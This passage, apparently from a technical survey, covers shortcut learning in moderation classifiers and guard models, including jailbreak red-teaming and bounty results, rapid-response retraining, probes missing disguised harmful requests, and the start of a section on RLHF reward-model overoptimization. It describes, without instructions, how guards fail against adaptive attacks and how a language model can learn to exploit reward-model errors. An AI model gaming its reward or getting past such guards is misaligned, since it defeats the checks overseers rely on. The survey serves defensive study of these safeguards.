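Suppose 100 comments in a training set contain the word "Muslim" and 90 of them are toxic. An editor copies each comment, changing just enough to reverse its label but keeping "Muslim". The 90 toxic comments yield 90 harmless copies, and the 10 harmless comments yield 10 toxic copies. Suppose also that 45 of the original toxic comments contain "disgusting". The editor removes that word from the harmless copies of those 45 comments and adds it to 5 of the 10 toxic copies.

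| Word | Toxic before | Harmless before | Toxic after | Harmless after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslim" | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| "disgusting" | 45 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Before the edits, a model could lower its average loss on these comments from 0.69 to 0.33 by relying on the word "Muslim". After the edits, the best it can predict from that word alone is a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. Learning the word therefore no longer helps, though the model can still use "disgusting" to predict the label.

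Dixon and colleagues balanced their counts by adding harmless passages from Wikipedia. Those passages also differ from comments in style, so the classifier could learn style as a new surface feature. An edited copy, by contrast, differs from its original only where the editor changed it.

### Counterfactually edited examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit favourable film reviews to make them unfavourable, and vice versa, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Editing each review took about five minutes.

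The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on original and edited test reviews. One is a support vector machine that uses word counts, and the other is BERT.

| Training reviews | Word counts, original | Word counts, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edited copies | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

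The word-count classifier did little better than guessing on edited reviews when it was trained only on originals. It had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers had no reason to change such words, so the words stopped predicting the label once the edited copies were added to the training set. On the original test, each classifier scored less than two percentage points lower when trained on the mixed set than when trained on the same number of original reviews.

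The gain on edited reviews overstates the benefit, because the same kind of worker edited both the training and the test reviews. Text from other sources gives a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and the mixed training set gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For example, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

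However, balancing the counts also stops valid evidence from predicting the label if the editors leave that evidence unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference. The premise describes two children eating a pizza, and an editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" is in both versions of the hypothesis, so it occurs equally often under both labels. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers, and then fail to detect that "three children" contradicts the premise.

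Joshi and He sorted edits by type and trained models on one type at a time. In an inference task, a model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. But it scored only 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary model. Training on one type of edit helped more with other types in a second task, answering yes-or-no questions. There, training on single-word replacements improved accuracy on every other type tested, by 2 to 12 points. In the inference data, the crowd workers' edits also strengthened two known shortcuts, negation and word overlap.

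*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that augmented data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data for natural language inference. Differences in the variety of edits may partly explain why the film reviews gave a different result, since Joshi and He found that accuracy on data from another source rose with the number of edit types in training.

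Language models can produce varied edits with less human labor. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) let a model rewrite reviews more freely than a minimal edit allows, and in some settings this worked better than human edits. Someone still has to decide what the model should change. *SALAD* (2025) prompts a language model with the kinds of word that matter most to the label, but for natural language inference it only turns true hypotheses into false ones and false into true, so examples labeled "possibly true" get no edits.

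### Training for the worst-off group

If the training data already contain some exceptions to the shortcut, a developer can make them count for more without writing new ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments are harmless and mention Muslims. One rule is wrong on 60 of these and 40 of the others, for an overall error rate of 1%. Another is wrong on 3% of both groups. Ordinary training prefers the first rule because its average error is lower. Worst-group training prefers the second, because it minimises

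max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues call their version group DRO and define a group for each combination of label and surface feature. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. For MultiNLI, they group sentence pairs by label and by whether they contain a negation word such as "nobody".

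At first the method hardly helped on two of the three datasets. Large networks can memorise every training example, including the 56 exceptions, so the loss falls to almost zero in every group, leaving nothing to correct. The researchers therefore stopped training before the networks had memorised the data.

| Dataset | Surface feature | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO stopped early, average | Group DRO stopped early, worst group |
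|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone doesn't explain the improvement. With ordinary training, it reduced accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 6.7%.

Even with group DRO, a large gap can remain between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO's accuracy on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, as 89.9% on average but 70.0% on the worst group. Group DRO can also reduce accuracy on majority groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that on one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the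 minority examples from almost zero to about 50% but lowered it on the majority.

The main limitation is that the developer usually has to know the groups. Some methods need no group labels for training but still use them to choose settings. One of these, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. In the comparison in *SAGE* (2026), its accuracy on the worst CelebA group was 81.1% when researchers chose its settings with group labels. Without them it was 40.6%, about the same as ordinary training. A method called DISC reached 88.7% on the worst Waterbirds group without any group labels, but a developer still needs labels for testing to tell whether such a method has worked.

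### Examples written to fool the current model

A developer can pay people to look for a classifier's failures, without having to name the shortcut in advance. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *Learning from the Worst*. They began with a model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless statements that they hoped the model would misclassify, and they saw its output as they worked. The researchers then trained a new model with these statements included, and the annotators tried to make that one fail too. There were four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. From the second round on, half of the entries were made by changing another entry just enough to reverse its label.

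In the first round, 54.7% of the entries that annotators wrote to fool the model succeeded. The share fell to 34.3%, then 27.8%, and was still 27.7% in the last round, after three rounds of retraining. The model may have improved more at the end than the figures show, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder examples.

On HateCheck, the functional tests described earlier, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. The best system in the original HateCheck study, Perspective API, scored 77%. This is some evidence of transfer, since HateCheck came from a separate project, but the two projects weren't fully independent. In the second round, the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests for similar ones.

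The intermediate results show that fixing some errors can cause others. The second model correctly identified 91% of HateCheck's hateful statements but only 67% of its harmless ones, fewer than the first model did. It also fit the first round's examples too closely. Its F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, was 90 on test entries from that round but 63 on entries from the third round, where the first model scored 66.

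The models partly learned the annotators' habits. Several annotators had reused sentence templates, changing only the group they mentioned, until Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. A model performed substantially worse on entries by people whose work it hadn't seen in training, and from then on the researchers used such entries for about half of every test set. An operator would also need to check false positives on its own traffic, because 54% of the statements in the new dataset were hateful, while very few are on most services.

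### Variants of a newly found failure

Recruiting and training annotators takes months, which is too slow when an attack is already spreading. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a faster repair for guard models in *Rapid Response*. They took one successful jailbreak from each of six known strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each, applying the same approach to other harmful requests. They then retrained a guard model on these variants and harmless requests, and set its threshold so it would refuse about as often as before.

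The retrained guard reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three protected language models. It reduced the success rate of attacks using altered versions of those strategies, which it hadn't seen, by 93.6%. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% after retraining on the single examples alone and 1.3% after retraining on the full set of generated variants.

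Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks, much like an automated version of AOL's word list. The patterns worked well against the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effectiveness than the retrained guard did when the strategies were altered. The guard had therefore learned something more general than the wording of the examples.

The "out-of-distribution" attacks in the study are variants of the six strategies in the training data, so none of this tests an entirely new strategy. The result therefore resembles Lowd and Meek's finding that retraining restores a spam filter after a known attack. The test of harmless requests was also easy. It used real ChatGPT conversations from the same collection as the harmless training examples. The collection's makers had filtered out inappropriate content, so it probably contained few requests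 that sound dangerous but aren't, such as those defenders and biologists make.

Rapid retraining also depends on someone noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume the operator can identify a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. This assumption is reasonable when each failure does little damage, but retraining comes too late if a single answer can cause a catastrophe.

### Classifiers trained to disagree

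Worst-group training can't help if the training set has no exceptions to emphasise. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that a classifier trained the ordinary way correctly labelled 64.9% of the worst Waterbirds group when 95% of training pictures had the usual background, and 46.4% when all of them did.

Suppose that every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could fit the labels perfectly by judging either the animal or the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method called DivDis, which trains both classifiers, using two output layers on the same network, and then asks a person which one is right.

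To push the classifiers apart, DivDis uses a second set of photographs without labels. It trains both classifiers to fit the labelled photographs while making their verdicts on the unlabelled ones as close to independent as possible. The measure of dependence is the mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))],

where a and b are the two classifiers' verdicts and the sum covers every combination. If the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels equally often on grass and sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier produce each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. Then p(a, b) always equals p(a)p(b), so I is 0. If the two always agreed, I would be 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if they always disagreed, which is useful because a classifier that simply reverses another's verdicts relies on the same feature.

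When the two classifiers disagree about a photograph, one of them must be wrong, but the labelled data can't show which. Their disagreements can therefore reveal possible blind spots, such as cows on sand, that nobody has thought of yet. DivDis selects the photographs on which the classifiers disagree most, and a person labels them. In principle, one labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose between the classifiers, though the experiments usually used 16 labels.

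On a version of Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis classified 82.4% of the worst group correctly. Two ordinary networks trained separately reached 34.8%, because both relied on the simpler feature. On the joined pictures of digits and vehicles from the research on simplicity bias, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while ordinary training and group DRO did no better than guessing.

It did less well on the original CelebA dataset. Without group labels, it reached 55.0% on the worst group, better than Just Train Twice without them but far worse than Just Train Twice with them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that methods of this kind depend heavily on which unlabelled data they use, and that training more classifiers doesn't solve the problem.

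A filter's operator has plenty of unlabelled messages, but if one in 1,000 is harmful, few will combine real harm with harmless-looking words. The messages won't include attacks that nobody has tried yet. Two classifiers can also agree on a wrong answer.

A different safeguard is to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) trained such detectors on examples written by a language model, for toxicity classification among other tasks, and reported very few false alarms. A detector like this can send a new kind of message to a person, but it is less likely to help when a message looks familiar and the classifier misjudges it because of a shortcut.

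### What happens to the remaining shortcuts

Most of these methods remove only shortcuts that someone has already noticed or that a particular set of examples reveals. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once, but notes that unknown shortcuts and the interactions between shortcuts need further study. Removing one shortcut can also make a classifier worse on some inputs. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues (2023) on image classifiers in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another, and gives a mathematical account of how this can happen.

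In Alavi's simplest model, the real evidence and each shortcut add a fixed weight to a total or subtract it. A shortcut that indicates the correct verdict with probability ρ in the training data has a weight of ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), so one that is right 82% of the time has a weight of about 1.5. Suppose a toxicity filter gives a weight of 1.0 to a comment's meaning, 1.5 to its length (because toxic comments tend to be short) and 1.0 to whether it contains an identity term. The table shows the total in favour of the correct verdict for four harmless comments. The filter passes each comment only if its total is positive.

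| Harmless comment | Original filter | Identity terms balanced | Length balanced too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no identity term | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Long, identity term | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Short, no identity term | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Short, identity term | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

With the identity terms balanced, the filter still flags the short comment that contains one, and it now also flags the short comment without one. That comment had passed only because its lack of an identity term made up for its length. The filter now treats people who mention their identity the same as everyone else, but it makes more mistakes on these four types of comment than before.

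Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on others. A developer doesn't have to find every shortcut, because all groups are safe once the real evidence outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. Experiments with neural networks on images showed the same pattern, but the proof covers only simple linear models with independent shortcuts. Since a repair can lower accuracy on some groups, an operator should compare results for every group before and after it, including groups it wasn't meant to affect.

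Automatic editing adds another risk, because the editor may change the real evidence and keep the old label. If the real evidence is right with probability p and one shortcut remains, which is right with probability ρ, the model tolerates a share of bad edits up to

(p − ρ)/(2p − 1).

With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, the limit is 12.5%. If no shortcut remains, ρ is effectively 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. The limit is lower when one class is rare, as harmful messages usually are. In a simulation with otherwise perfect training data, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero once the model had fitted that edit. With stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every example exactly, the model could again tolerate some bad edits.

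Alavi also tested a procedure that looks for shortcuts in a model's own mistakes. When it could choose from a library of exact edits, it picked the right ones and, on two image benchmarks, beat methods that use group labels. When generative models had to produce the edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. A developer who finds a shortcut automatically therefore still needs edits that change the shortcut and nothing else.

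## Classifiers that read context and written policies

Balancing the training examples can stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, but it can't supply information that the input lacks. "Are you home alone tonight?" may come from a worried parent or a stalker, and a classifier that gets only those five words can't distinguish them. A richer proxy uses more of the information relevant to the target.

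Some of the extra information comes from pretraining, where a language model can learn that "nuking the leftovers" means reheating them without labeled examples of the phrase. The rest has to be in the input. Earlier messages can show who is writing to whom. A chatbot's answer shows what a request led to, since a vague question about locks might get history or instructions. A written policy lists what the operator forbids, and a medical forum may forbid different things than a children's game.

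A classifier that reads more context can still be gamed, because the sender of a request usually writes the earlier messages too and can make up a reassuring story in them.

### One request, three classifiers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email from "our IT department" asking staff to confirm their passwords. Thieves send such emails to steal passwords, and security trainers send harmless imitations to teach staff to recognise them. This chatbot belongs to a firm that runs such training.

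A word filter that lists "password" flags the request, but it also flags questions from people who have forgotten their passwords. If the firm removes the word, the filter allows the request whether it comes from the trainer or the thief.

A fine-tuned guard model has learned from examples labelled under a fixed list of harms. It can recognise that the email would imitate an official sender to obtain passwords, and can distinguish this from a question about a forgotten password, so it would probably classify the request as fraud. The firm can't easily add an exception for training exercises, because the model learned the list during fine-tuning. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard models, which were trained and evaluated on one particular list, at first with six categories and later with 13.

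A policy-reading model receives the firm's rules together with the request. The rules might forbid emails that imitate a real organisation to obtain passwords, but allow practice emails for an exercise the customer has registered. The firm's software can add the registration record to the model's input.

| Classifier | What it uses | Trainer's request | Thief's identical request |
|---|---|---|---|
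| Word filter | One word | Flag (wrong) | Flag (right) |
| Fine-tuned guard model | The meaning of the request and a fixed list of harms | Probably flag (wrong) | Probably flag (right) |
| Policy-reading model | The request, the firm's rules and the registration record | Pass, if it applies the rules correctly | Flag, if it applies the rules correctly |

The trainer and the thief send the same words, so the classifier can tell them apart only by the registration record. If the rule instead allowed practice emails from anyone who mentioned an exercise, a thief could get through by mentioning one, which would make the richer classifier easier to game than the word filter.

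### Policies in plain words

OpenAI released the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes it as a pair of open-weight reasoning models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that classify content by whatever policy the operator supplies. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving a verdict.

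*PolicyGuard* (2026) shows how an operator might use it. The researchers wrote a plain-language policy file to stop confidential data from leaking through coding assistants. They gave the same file to the 20-billion-parameter model, as its instructions, and to three general-purpose models. An operator can therefore change models without rewriting the policy, but would need to check that the verdicts stay the same.

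Such models are attractive mainly because operators can revise the rules quickly. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, writes that a new definition of hate speech can mean months of relabelling and retraining for a conventional classifier. With a policy-reading model, the operator edits a document. Willner says he produced a working classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people in about an hour. He hadn't tested it on a second set of examples, and he expected it to be somewhat less accurate on them.

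Willner co-founded Zentropi, whose product runs on a policy-reading model called CoPE. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. General language models tend to apply the idea of harm they learned in safety training, regardless of the policy they are given. To counter this, they used "contradictory example training", which aims to teach the model to interpret policies instead of memorising them. If a comment violates one policy but is acceptable under another, the comment alone doesn't predict the label, as with the edited film reviews.

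Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters, is at least as accurate as the leading general models in seven areas of harm, at about 1% of their size. These figures come from CoPE's makers, so an operator should want independent tests before relying on them. The speed claims also need checking. The paper gives a response time of under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, while Willner's article gives the same figure for a consumer graphics card. According to the paper, a model that takes more than 100 milliseconds can't filter content in real time, and a figure of "under 200" doesn't show that CoPE meets that limit.

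Willner acknowledges that the approach works only for rules people can reach reasonable agreement on. A ban on anything that "feels creepy" may be too vague for a machine to apply. He adds that accuracy in other languages is hard to confirm, and that most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines their labellers followed. Without them, a tester can't give the model the policy behind the labels.

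### Whether the verdict depends on the policy

A model can receive a policy and still base its verdict on something else. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested for this with minimal pairs in which only the policy differed. They took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rules it broke. The content was now acceptable, so the verdict should have changed to "safe".

DynaGuard-8B, a specialised policy-reading guard, made the correct change in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. The policy affected every model's verdicts. When the researchers deleted all the rules, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points, because the models then called almost everything safe. But many of DynaGuard's verdicts evidently didn't depend on the specific rule the content broke. In the earlier example, a guard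 with this fault might keep flagging the trainer's emails after the firm had allowed them.

The order of the rules shouldn't matter either. When Li and colleagues shuffled them, DynaGuard's accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed about as accurate (77.3% before and 77.7% after), but about 11% of its verdicts were inconsistent across orders.

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the guards' reliance on position and on prior ideas of harm. When their model, LPG-4B, labels content unsafe, it must also name the rule that the content breaks. It replaces most of the written reasoning with ten steps of internal computation, which makes it about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning. They report an average accuracy of 84.5%. But results for such guards vary a good deal between tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its guard, also with 4 billion parameters,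 was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark of user-defined policies and 71.8% on another.

An operator can run the deletion test on its own policy before relying on a model that reads policies. If the model gives the same verdict after the operator removes the only rule that supports it, revising the policy won't reliably change the model's verdicts.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on data generated from written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then use automatic methods to translate these examples,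 paraphrase them and rewrite them in the form of known attacks. They fine-tune classifiers on the results.

To change the rules, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier, as Anthropic did to reduce Fable 5's false positives. This is slower than editing a policy that the model reads directly, but it avoids months of collecting and labelling data by hand. The permitted categories are essential for limiting false positives because they supply harmless examples on dangerous-sounding subjects, which Google's early toxicity model lacked.

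The system checks the request with an input classifier, then rescores the answer with an output classifier after every token. If the output score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions with very different drawbacks. They invited outsiders to attack a prototype (red-teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions on a subject. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a real service.

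For the later version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, this version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. False positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, which make up only a small part of ordinary traffic. The version added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. The paper reports no human red-teaming of this version, so the evidence of resistance to human attackers comes from the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

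### Reading the request and the answer together

An answer such as "Yes, the second one would work" can't be understood without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this when one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer alone. They therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

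The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the first version, a small language model did the initial check and passed on about 10% of traffic, but they replaced it with a linear probe in the final version.

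A linear probe works on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, much as a naive Bayes filter adds up the weights of words. Activations carry far more information than single words because the language model has combined each word with its context. They also require no extra computation, since the chatbot has to compute them anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

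A probe that produces a score at every token could stop a harmless answer because of one odd word. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, the system combines their scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination did better than either alone, probably because their errors were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers.

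The table compares the four systems. A serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious flaws found by red-teamers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
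| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, mostly because it sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the older pair still added about 24% to the cost of running a chatbot, the final system would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. Like Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, the 0.05% presumably includes correct refusals, and it is an average over all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more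 often than the separate classifiers did.

The evidence on resistance is weaker because red-teamers found so few flaws. They found only one in 198,000 attempts. At the older pair's rate they would have found about four, but the difference could plausibly be luck. The tests also used different chatbots, target questions and rewards. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade with a small language model, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

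### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe on the activations of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade passes a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, a language model reads the request and decides. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the second stage checks every exchange with a high score.

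If c is the cost of the probe, C the cost of the language model and d the share of requests passed on, the average cost per request is

c + dC.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so let C be 1 and c be 0.0001. If the probe sends 2% of requests to the language model, the average cost is 0.0001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0201, or about one fiftieth of the cost of using the language model on every request. If the language model costs $1 per 1,000 requests, screening a million requests costs $1,000 with the language model alone and about $20 with the cascade.

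At about one fiftieth of the cost, the cascade had a lower test loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The loss was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of requests, which by the same formula costs about a twelfth as much as using Flash every time. (The paper's appendix gives 3% in one place.)

It may seem odd that a cascade could beat its own best component. An invented example with 100,000 requests shows how this can happen:

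| Classifier | Mistakes on 98,000 clear requests | Mistakes on 2,000 uncertain requests | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Language model alone | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Cascade | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The language model is better overall, but the probe is better on requests where the probe's score is extreme. The cascade uses each where it makes fewer mistakes. It can't correct the probe's 100 confident mistakes, because the language model never receives those requests. If those requests share a recognisable feature, they form a blind spot that the second stage doesn't remove.

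The size of Google's improvement is uncertain because the error ranges for the cascade and for Flash alone overlap. In the test loss, Kramár and colleagues also weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and 25 times as heavily as a false positive on a harmless question about cybersecurity. A classifier can therefore have a low loss and still block many defenders. Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of short, harmless cybersecurity requests, and the probe the researchers selected flagged 6.7%.

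Without the cascade, the probes didn't beat the best language model. In the paper's main results, Flash had the lowest loss, at 2.04%, and the best probe had a loss of 2.38%, although the paper's text claims that one probe outperformed all the language models tested.

Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. Most probes in the study were trained only on short inputs. The simplest one averages its score over all the tokens and missed 99% of harmful requests in very long inputs, because a short harmful passage hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens and missed 3%.

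That repair works for long inputs, but Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When another language model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, Flash missed 21% of the rewritten requests that still produced harmful answers, and the selected probe missed 42%.

### A small classifier that kept pace

Richer classifiers take more computing to run, and they aren't always more accurate. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that processes a text once and gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. It averaged an F1 of 82.9 on 13 public tests. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning first, scored 82.1 with about 1 billion parameters and 82.5 with 3 billion, while using roughly 100 times as much computing.

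LeanGuard and GuardReasoner differ in design and pretraining as well as in reasoning, so Na also trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter language model on the same examples with and without the written reasoning. The F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When he had the released GuardReasoner write its reasoning again several times, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Most verdicts were apparently fixed before the model wrote its reasoning.

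LeanGuard's advantage was much larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 44.8% of harmful inputs, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. Na explains that the reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1. Many harmless inputs then have almost the same score as harmful ones, and changing the threshold does little to separate them.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a 300-million-parameter classifier from their company, Fastino Labs. Its average F1 on requests was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of six much larger guards. The classifier's input includes names and descriptions of possible harms, so an operator can choose which to check. This is less flexible than a free-form policy because the operator can choose only from the tasks the model supports.

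Na offers two readings of his result. Moderation may not need written reasoning, because deciding whether a text is harmful takes a single judgement rather than many steps, or current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Some of his findings favour the second reading. LeanGuard needed only the first 512 tokens of each input to match the smaller reasoning guard, which Na attributes to benchmark texts that are short or have their decisive content near the start. A linear boundary in the classifier's internal representation separated harmful from harmless inputs with an area under the curve of 0.926. Such benchmarks contain few of the long conversations and complicated rules that would make an operator want a richer classifier.

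In BELLS, general models did better than specialised guards, which also seems to conflict with this result, but those models were much larger than the reasoning guards Na tested. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy involves several steps, combines rules or requires the model to look something up. The deletion test by Li and colleagues supports this, since reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's rate of correct changes from 64% to 82% when only the rules changed. An operator whose rules rarely change may therefore do as well with a small classifier like LeanGuard, while one that often revises its policy has more reason to pay for a reasoning model.

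## What happens when a model is trained against a learned proxy

The classifiers described so far decide what happens to one message, page or answer. A developer can also use a learned score to train another model, and flaws in the score then shape that model's behavior. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If it gives the answers rewards r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). This probability is 73% when the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The developer then trains a language model to write answers with high rewards.

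Training a model against a learned proxy puts more pressure on the proxy than spammers put on a filter. A spammer learns only whether a message got through, has no reason to improve it further once it does, and still needs it to sell something. In RLHF, the training program gets an exact reward for every answer and makes high-scoring answers more likely, however high the scores already are. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer and the language model occasionally writes one, training will make such answers more common, even though nobody intended to game the score.

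### Keeping the model close to where it started

Developers usually limit this by penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. If training changes nothing, the KL divergence is 0. If the starting model chose equally among 1,000 answers and the trained one always gives the same one of them, it is ln(1,000), or 6.9.

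With a penalty of λ for each unit of KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/λ), where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model and r(y) is its score from the reward model. Suppose the starting model gives a good, short answer 90% of the time and a worse, padded one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly gives the short answer 2 points and the padded one 3. With λ = 1, the best policy pads 23% of its answers. With λ = 0.2, it pads 94%, because the weaker penalty allows stronger optimization against the same reward model error.

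### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimized against a learned proxy before the optimization does harm. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the larger model's choices, and then optimized against these proxies in two ways.

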